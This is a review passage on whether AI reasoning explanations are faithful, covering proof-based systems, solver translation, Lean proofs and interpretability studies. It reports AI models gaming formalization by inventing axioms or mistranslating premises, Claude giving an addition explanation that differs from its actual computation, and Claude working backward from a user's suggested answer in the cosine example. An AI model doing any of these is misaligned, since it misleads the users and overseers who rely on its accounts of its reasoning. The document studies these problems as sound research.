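ProofWriter provides better evidence than EntailmentBank. On EntailmentBank, the two comparison systems may have guessed when the context was wrong, and guessing among four options gives 25%, while Selection-Inference could answer "Unknown". On ProofWriter, the system that writes a whole proof and then an answer lost only about 4 points without the facts, while Selection-Inference lost almost 49. The whole-proof system therefore can't have needed a valid proof for most of its correct answers.

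But the remaining 29.5% accuracy is odd. The paper reports that Selection-Inference answered "Unknown" to 69.7% of these questions, so it gave a definite answer to 30.3%. If both figures cover the same questions, about 97% of the definite answers were right, although no valid proof was possible and guessing would give about 50%.

Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the whole-proof system may look for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. Their own selector could do the same. If the question is whether the eagle sees the rabbit, the selector could pick the rule that blue things see the rabbit. The inference model might then conclude that it does, even though nothing in the context shows that the eagle is blue.

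### What the restrictions guarantee

The design guarantees a connected trace, apart from occasional formatting failures, but it guarantees a valid one only if every inference is correct. On ProofWriter, the inference model drew the right conclusion from correct selections at least 99.9% of the time. On EntailmentBank, only 64% of its conclusions were close enough to the reference on an automatic measure, though some of the others may have been correct but worded differently.

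The design doesn't show why the selector chose its statements. The selector receives the question and, for science questions, the answer options, so it could favour "more runways" because of something it learned in training and then pick the statements that lead there, like the dominant selector in a highlight model. The model that scores traces also receives the question, so it can favour some conclusions over others. If the context contained equally good evidence for giving pilots feedback, the finished trace would not show that the system had left it out.

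Each step is still the output of a large neural network. The trace records which statements the inference model received and what it concluded, but not how it reached that conclusion.

### Proofs from the model's own beliefs

Selection-Inference needs somebody to supply the relevant facts. In Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, the model supplies them itself. Entailer works backwards from each possible answer:

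1. It turns the answer into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity", and gives it a direct score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.
2. It generates premises that might entail the statement, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.
3. It scores each premise for truth, and separately scores whether the premises entail the statement.
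4. It multiplies these scores to get a proof score.
5. It tries to prove the premises in the same way, and keeps a further step only if that step raises the score.

The system then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof. In an invented example, the direct score for the armor statement is 0.55, the premises score 0.98 and 0.99, and the inference scores 0.97. The proof replaces an uncertain statement with two that the model rates as almost certain, and its score is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94. The method helps less with simple facts. The model is already very confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system, and splitting this into two statements about mass doesn't make it easier to judge.

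Tafjord and colleagues count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They need this check because the generator will write premises for almost any statement. An early version supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

Answering through proofs had little effect on Entailer's accuracy. It answered 75.2% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when it chose answers by direct scores alone. Six annotators from the researchers' institute compared one-step proofs for 100 correct answers with explanations from another question-answering system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of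 Macaw's explanations. These ratings don't cover wrong answers, for which a good explanation would have to expose the mistake.

The researchers examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct scores gave the right answer. A third of the errors came from false beliefs and almost half from bad reasoning. One proof used the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit to conclude that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both premises are reasonable, but the strawberry is an exception to the first. A reader can find such an error in the proof, which is a clear advantage over an unexplained wrong answer.

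Tafjord and colleagues call a proof truthful if it reflects the model's beliefs and faithful if the answer follows from it. By their account, Entailer's proofs are faithful by definition, because the system always gives the answer with the highest-scoring proof. The winning proof accurately describes the system's last step, but it leaves out the proofs for the other options, so a reader can't tell whether a winning score of 0.94 beat 0.10 or 0.93. It also doesn't explain why the network gave a premise a score of 0.98.

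The proof also does not describe how the same network answers without one. When the researchers let the system choose the answer with the highest score, whether or not that score came from a proof, its choice differed from the best-proved answer on 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions.

### Letting a solver draw the conclusions

Selection-Inference and Entailer rely on a language model for every inference. Other systems use a language model only to translate the problem into logic or code, and leave the inferences to a solver, a conventional program that follows exact rules. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model writes the problem in a symbolic language, a solver computes the answer, and a language model or a set of rules translates the result back into ordinary words. According to the paper, the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is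 correct.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues make the same division in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their language model writes a symbolic plan, and a solver executes it. For the question about TV owners, the plan could be the single line "0.30 × 0.24". The solver runs this line to get 0.072, or 7.2%, so changing 0.24 to 0.20 would certainly change the answer to 6%. With an ordinary chain of thought, researchers have to test whether the answer depends on the text.

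The record therefore shows exactly how the solver got from the formulas to the answer. The translation from text into formulas is open to doubt, because a neural network still does it. Suppose a text states that only kind people are quiet and that Charlie is kind. Is Charlie quiet? In the formulas below, ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then".

| | "Only kind people are quiet" | Solver's answer |
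|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | ∀x (Quiet(x) → Kind(x)) | Unknown |
| Mistranslation | ∀x (Kind(x) → Quiet(x)) | True |

The text allows kind people who aren't quiet, so the right answer is "unknown". The mistranslation reverses the rule, and the solver then correctly derives that Charlie is quiet. Its proof is valid and faithfully records what the solver did, but it uses a rule the text doesn't state. Anyone who can read the formula and compares it with the sentence can still see the error.

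A solver can't detect this kind of error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The first kind is obvious, but the mistranslation above is of the second kind and runs without an error. *Prove What You Can* (2026) notes that one wrong quantifier or missing premise can ruin the whole program, so the risk also grows with the length of the text. If a model translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it translates a ten-sentence text correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

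LINC, another system from 2023, makes several translations and takes a majority vote over the solver's answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). With three independent translations that are each correct 80% of the time, at least two are correct 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. But if the model mistranslates the word "only" the same way each time, the vote won't correct the mistake.

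A translator that has read the question could also write whatever premises make a proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that this was rare when one model wrote the translation and the proof together. Separating the two stages didn't prevent it. GPT-5 made up axioms while writing the proof, which researchers could detect by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, which a language model acting as judge could not detect. *CPUNeSy* (2026) tries to stop invented premises by checking that the source text supports each premise before the solver may use it.

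### Checking the translation

One way to check a formula is to have a model translate it back into English and then into logic again, and compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applied round-trip checks to 227 rules from Texas statutes. These checks need no reference translation, but they can miss an error in the original translation. For example, the wrong formula about Charlie would become "All kind people are quiet", which translates back into the same wrong formula.

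Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second translation by a language model. They also allow for sentences with more than one meaning. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one book that all of them read. Their system checks a formula in four steps:

1. The grammar produces the possible readings of the sentence.
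2. A program converts each reading it can handle into a formula.
3. A solver looks for a situation in which this formula and the model's formula differ. For the two translations about Charlie, a single kind person who isn't quiet is enough.
4. If no such situation exists for one of the readings, the system certifies the model's formula. It rejects the formula only after a complete search, and otherwise gives no verdict.

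To test this, Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of them with one deliberate error in the formula. FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. The best language model judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A larger, newer model might do much better.

The check made the solver's answers more reliable but left many questions unanswered. On ProofWriter, when the solver used the first translation that ran, it answered 76.5% of all questions correctly, and about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. When it used only certified translations, it made no errors but answered just 25.5% of the questions, because one uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. On two similar datasets, it answered 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, again without errors.

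These datasets use simple, repetitive English. Clark and Katz also wrote separate conversion rules for each kind of dataset, with a language model's help, and tried them out on benchmark examples. The perfect scores are therefore little evidence of performance on contracts or news articles. Even in simple English, the grammar allows readings that people would rarely intend. For example, FOL-Proof accepted formulas meaning "no A is P" for five sentences of the form "Some A is not P".

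Researchers have also begun to translate models' chains of thought from ordinary language into logic so that a solver can check them. *VeriCoT* translates each step and identifies the premises it rests on, which may come from the source text, common knowledge or earlier steps. The solver checks whether the step follows from those premises, and a person can check the premises themselves.

The translator must not correct the reasoning. If a model writes "Charlie is kind, so he is quiet", a helpful translator might add the missing rule and make a bad step valid. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this problem because a faithful translation must preserve the errors that the check is meant to find.

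In *NSF-CoT*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) apply formal verification to chains of thought about a supplied text. They object that existing faithfulness checks often test only whether changing the chain changes the answer, not whether anything supports the steps. Both checks are needed, because a model can rely on a bad argument or write a good one that it did not use.

### Proofs checked in Lean

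In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs of new mathematical theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model it has not made public, about 45% of which included Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Xena, a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, explains how to interpret such a check in its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's theorem, which is the translation problem again.

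In the post's example, two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. An error that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If the formal statement covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a proof of far less than the full theorem.

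Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything. If the formal statement matches the main theorem and the code passes the check, the theorem holds, however the model arrived at it.

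A proof can also pass the check even if no one can follow it. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it on his own machine. A proof of that length can establish that a theorem is true without showing readers why.

A Lean proof contains the definitions and steps that lead to the theorem. It doesn't need to include the failed attempts, the special cases that suggested the right idea, or the order in which the model found the parts. A model that adapted an older proof and a model that tried thousands of approaches until one worked could produce the same file.

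OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning alongside the October proofs. For an earlier release of ten results in August, Willison (2026) describes a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its unpublished reasoning traces. That document is a free-text explanation written after the proof. Lean can't check it, and without the traces, readers outside OpenAI can't compare it with what the model wrote while it was working.

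## Explanations compared with activity inside the model

Most tests of explanations change the input or the written reasoning and record what happens to the answer. These tests can show what the answer depended on, but not the steps the model took to reach it. In the parcel example, only evidence from inside the model could show whether it divided the numbers or added up their digits. Unlearning and CC-SHAP don't reveal intermediate results either.

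Researchers look for intermediate results in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

### Probes, interventions and attribution graphs

A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers train on activations. For example, they could collect activations from many texts whose rules make Charlie either kind or not kind, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about whether Charlie is kind. In an activation intervention, researchers change some of the activations while the model is running, without changing the text. If the answer changes, the altered activations influence it.

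An attribution graph traces how a model gets from one particular prompt to its next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one at Anthropic:

1. Train a substitute for part of the network. It consists of features, units that are inactive on most text and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. Run the substitute on the prompt and record the active features. Add error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make its output match the original model's exactly.
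3. Draw a link from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of a link is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Remove the nodes and links that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

Researchers then name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention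 showed that the answer depended on the information about Texas, whereas a probe could have shown only that the activations contained it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method that children learn at school. In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found two other paths running side by side:

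- One path works with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its explanation.

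The explanation is partly right, since the model did use a memorised sum of 6 and 9. But it describes carrying, which does not appear in the graph, and leaves out the rough estimate. As with the parcels, a prediction test on correct answers could not expose the error. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

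They also showed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 affects what the model writes. It is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. The claim that it does not carry is less secure, because it relies on the graph being complete. In a test on a smaller model, the best substitute network predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The error terms correct the output on each prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output through different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and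 they chose their published examples from these successes. The study therefore shows that a model can describe a standard method while using a different one, but not how often this happens.

### Finding a proof in the activations

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for whole proofs, using probes. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph.) In one of their questions from ProofWriter, the text says that Fiona is cold, and a series of rules makes her nice:

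| Statement | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | Given in the text | 0 |
| Fiona is green | Cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | Green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | Green and young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | Smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | Green and red | 5 |

Depth depends on the longest route to the final statement. "Fiona is green" supports "Fiona is nice" directly, but it is also four steps away by way of young, smart and red. The probes had to recover the depth of each statement, the distance between two statements on the same route, and whether two statements are directly linked. For each layer of the model, the procedure was as follows:

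1. Give the model the facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof. The model never receives the proof itself.
2. Average the activations over the tokens of that statement to get a list of numbers, z.
3. Predict the statement's depth as w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where training sets the weights w.
4. For two statements, apply a similar formula to the absolute differences between their lists, once to predict distance and once to predict a link.

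In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions improved quickly through the early layers, peaked around layer 25 and declined slightly towards the final layers. In one test proof, the researchers used the probes at layer 22 to redraw the graph and recovered five of its six links, adding few false ones.

The probes did far better than three baselines. In the first, the model read the statement without the facts and rules. In the second, word features replaced the activations. In the third, the researchers shuffled the correct depths, distances and links, and performance fell almost to chance, which shows that the probes were too simple to find a pattern in arbitrary labels.

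Still, the probes may depend partly on simpler information than a proof. Statements of depth 0 repeat sentences from the text, while the others don't, so activations that reflect repetition separate premises from conclusions. None of the baselines clearly rules this out. But repetition can't explain how the probes ordered the conclusions, which they did increasingly well towards the middle layers.

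The link predictions also add less than they seem to, because the links can mostly be recovered from the depths. In the test data, 90% of the pairs whose depths differ by one are linked, and these pairs account for 82% of all links. Guessing that two statements are linked whenever their depths differ by one would therefore give an F1 score of about 86%.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked the activations while the models wrote out their reasoning. As Qwen3-14B wrote, the researchers could recover more and more of the proof if its eventual answer was correct, but little more than at the start if it was wrong. Larger Qwen3 models generally showed more of the proof's structure than smaller ones, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version showed hardly any increase as it wrote.

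All of these tests use the reference proof from the dataset, not a proof the model gave as its explanation. If the model wrote a different valid proof, or a bad one, the probes would still measure how closely its activations match the reference. To test whether a model's own proof graph is faithful, researchers would have to train probes on many proofs and then check whether the activations fit the model's graph better than other graphs for the same answer.

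### Changing the activations towards the right proof

Information can be present in a network without affecting the answer. For example, the model that answers "true" to any question containing "quiet" might still encode the depth of every statement in its activations, because it learned to represent such relations when trained to predict text. A probe would then recover a proof that the model had not used to answer the question.

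Zhong and colleagues therefore intervened on Qwen3-4B. After the model had written 384 tokens, they located the tokens that mentioned statements from the proof. They then changed the layer 21 activations at those tokens in the direction that brought the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The change was at most 0.1% of the activations' overall size. In some runs they repeated this after 1,024 tokens, or after both 1,024 and 2,048.

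They used 121 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly and 121 that it had answered correctly, and ran each three times. The table shows how many of the 363 runs in each group ended with the right answer.

| | Originally wrong | Originally right |
|---|---|---|
| Activations unchanged | 47 (12.9%) | 332 (91.5%) |
| One change | 63 (17.4%) | 331 (91.2%) |
| Two changes | 71 (19.6%) | 336 (92.6%) |
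| Three changes | 73 (20.1%) | 334 (92.0%) |

The paper reports these gains as 34% to 55%, relative to the 47 runs that were correct without any intervention. As a share of all runs on the originally wrong questions, the gain is 4 to 7 percentage points, and about 80% of the runs stayed wrong. The effect still looks real, since every set of 121 runs with an intervention had more correct answers than any set without one.

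The intervention shows that these activations affect later computation, which the probes alone could not show. But the researchers calculated the direction of the change from the correct proof, so the change gave the model information about the solution. A model that normally ignored the proof structure might still benefit from this hint. The researchers also compare the intervention only with making no change. A stronger test would move the activations towards a particular wrong proof. If the model then gave the answer that proof leads to, the result would resemble the change from Austin to Sacramento.

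### The missing name in a two-step question

To answer which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, a person would first think of Ingmar Bergman and then of Sweden. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, check whether the name in a model's explanation also appears inside the model:

1. The model answers the question and then explains its answer.
2. Another language model picks out the intermediate name in the explanation, such as "Ingmar Bergman".
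3. A method called Patchscopes turns activations into words. The researchers apply it to the activations for the last token of "Persona" at several layers, where earlier research had found such names.
4. If any of the resulting descriptions contains the name, the explanation counts as faithful.

An explanation that names the wrong director can also pass, if the same wrong name appears in the activations.

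The table shows the results in percent. The two middle columns cover correct answers only.

| | Correct answers | Right name in explanation | Right name in activations | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3 | 77.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
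| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

Explanations of correct answers were more often faithful in all but the smallest of the four models. Even when a model answered correctly, the researchers found the right name in its activations only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, for instance by associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. In that case, an explanation that mentions Bergman states a true fact the model didn't use.

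Patchscopes could also have missed the name, and the test would then reject an accurate explanation. Or it could accept an inaccurate one, because the word "Persona" may bring up Bergman in the activations whatever the question is about. Finding his name there therefore doesn't show that the model used it to get to Sweden. To show that, researchers would have to replace the activations for Bergman with those for, say, an Italian director and see whether the answer changed to Italy.

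For classification, Bhan and colleagues do intervene on the model's activations. They find the direction that corresponds to a concept such as "business", subtract it with increasing strength, and measure how the probability of the predicted label changes. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that pass this test. On correctly classified news articles, Gemma 2 9B scored 96.0% and the larger 27B version scored 74.0%. On legal texts, they scored 56.0% and 53.0%. The method covers only concepts on a prepared list that a probe can detect, so it can't evaluate an unexpected reason.

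### Reasoning text checked against the computation

Researchers could compare many steps in a chain of thought with the model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand for a few prompts. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt said the user had got 4 as the answer. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it had got this by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely.

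The graph shows where a particular false step came from, while an unacknowledged hint in a hint test shows only that the text left something out. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph indicated that it actually worked from the square root of 64, and suggesting a different answer did not change its result.

Tracing every step of a long text this way would take too long, so other researchers have automated parts of the process. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a reasoning step is correct from measurements of its attribution graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected. Given one wrong and one right step in an arithmetic problem, the classifier rated the wrong one as more suspicious 92.5% of the time, compared with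 76.5% for the best method without graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the figures were 70.2% and 62.6%. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on GSM8K, so it had not learned any general sign of bad reasoning.

A step that this classifier flags may still be faithful. To evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model wrote 5 + 9 = 14 and then 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the right answer, 147. The original step was wrong, but it seems to have accurately recorded what the model was doing.

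*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a system for judging whether a chain of thought is faithful. It makes two graphs of the chain of thought, each with one node per sentence. In the internal graph, each node summarises an attribution graph traced for a few important tokens of the sentence. In the external graph, each node is an average of the sentence's activations at layer 15. The system classifies the text as unfaithful if the distance between the two graphs is above a threshold. Its accuracy was 69% to 78% on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone.

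Two features of the design weaken the claim that this compares what the model wrote with what it did. Both graphs come from the model's activations, so neither represents the meaning of the text independently. Both also link each sentence to the next and to sentences with similar numbers, without tracing how one sentence led to another. If the model derived its fourth sentence from its second, neither graph would necessarily show it.

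*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that translates activations into words at each phase of the reasoning. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. It then looks for words that distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts about the same question, and trains a linear classifier on how strongly they appear in each layer and phase. When the text was faithful, translated words related to the question's context remained prominent, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful texts, the context words faded early and there were more words about explaining and reporting.

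VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1 across five datasets. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing gives 0.5. The lead was often smaller on individual datasets. For example, VERITAS scored 0.852 for Qwen3 on the BonaFide dataset, while an ordinary probe on the last token of the reasoning scored 0.819.

CIE-Scorer and VERITAS both learn from labels that mark texts as faithful or unfaithful. All of the data for CIE-Scorer and four of the five datasets for VERITAS come from FaithCoT-Bench, where people assigned the labels using criteria such as whether the reasoning looks like a justification for an answer already chosen. High accuracy therefore shows only that activations help to predict the annotators' judgement. If a convincing text fooled the annotators, a detector that matched their labels perfectly would repeat the mistake.

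### When researchers misread the model

These methods assume that the model represents a concept in a form researchers can detect, that they are looking in the right place, and that they have named the concept correctly. When one of these assumptions fails, an accurate explanation can look unfaithful, as when Patchscopes misses Bergman's name. More dangerously, an unfaithful explanation can seem to be supported by activity inside the model, and a reader has few ways to notice the error.

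Suppose a company traces how its model chose between two applicants for a nursing job. The graph shows strong features for experience and none for gender, which matches the model's explanation. However, Anthropic's 2025 graphs treat attention as fixed. They show the information that attention moves between words, but not why the model attended to those words. If the model paid more attention to one applicant's experience because she was a woman, gender would have decided the outcome without appearing in the graph. This gap also kept Lindsey and colleagues from finding out why Claude used the suggested answer in the cosine problem. Anthropic has since begun to trace attention, but many questions about attention remain open.

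Interventions help catch misreadings, but like deletion tests they can create unnatural conditions, here combinations of activations that the model would never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the relevant features to six times their normal activation to make Claude give a synonym when the prompt asked for an opposite. The result shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from how it usually works.

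Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. In the nursing case, the company could catch the error without looking inside the model, by swapping the applicants' genders and rerunning the question, as Matton and colleagues did.
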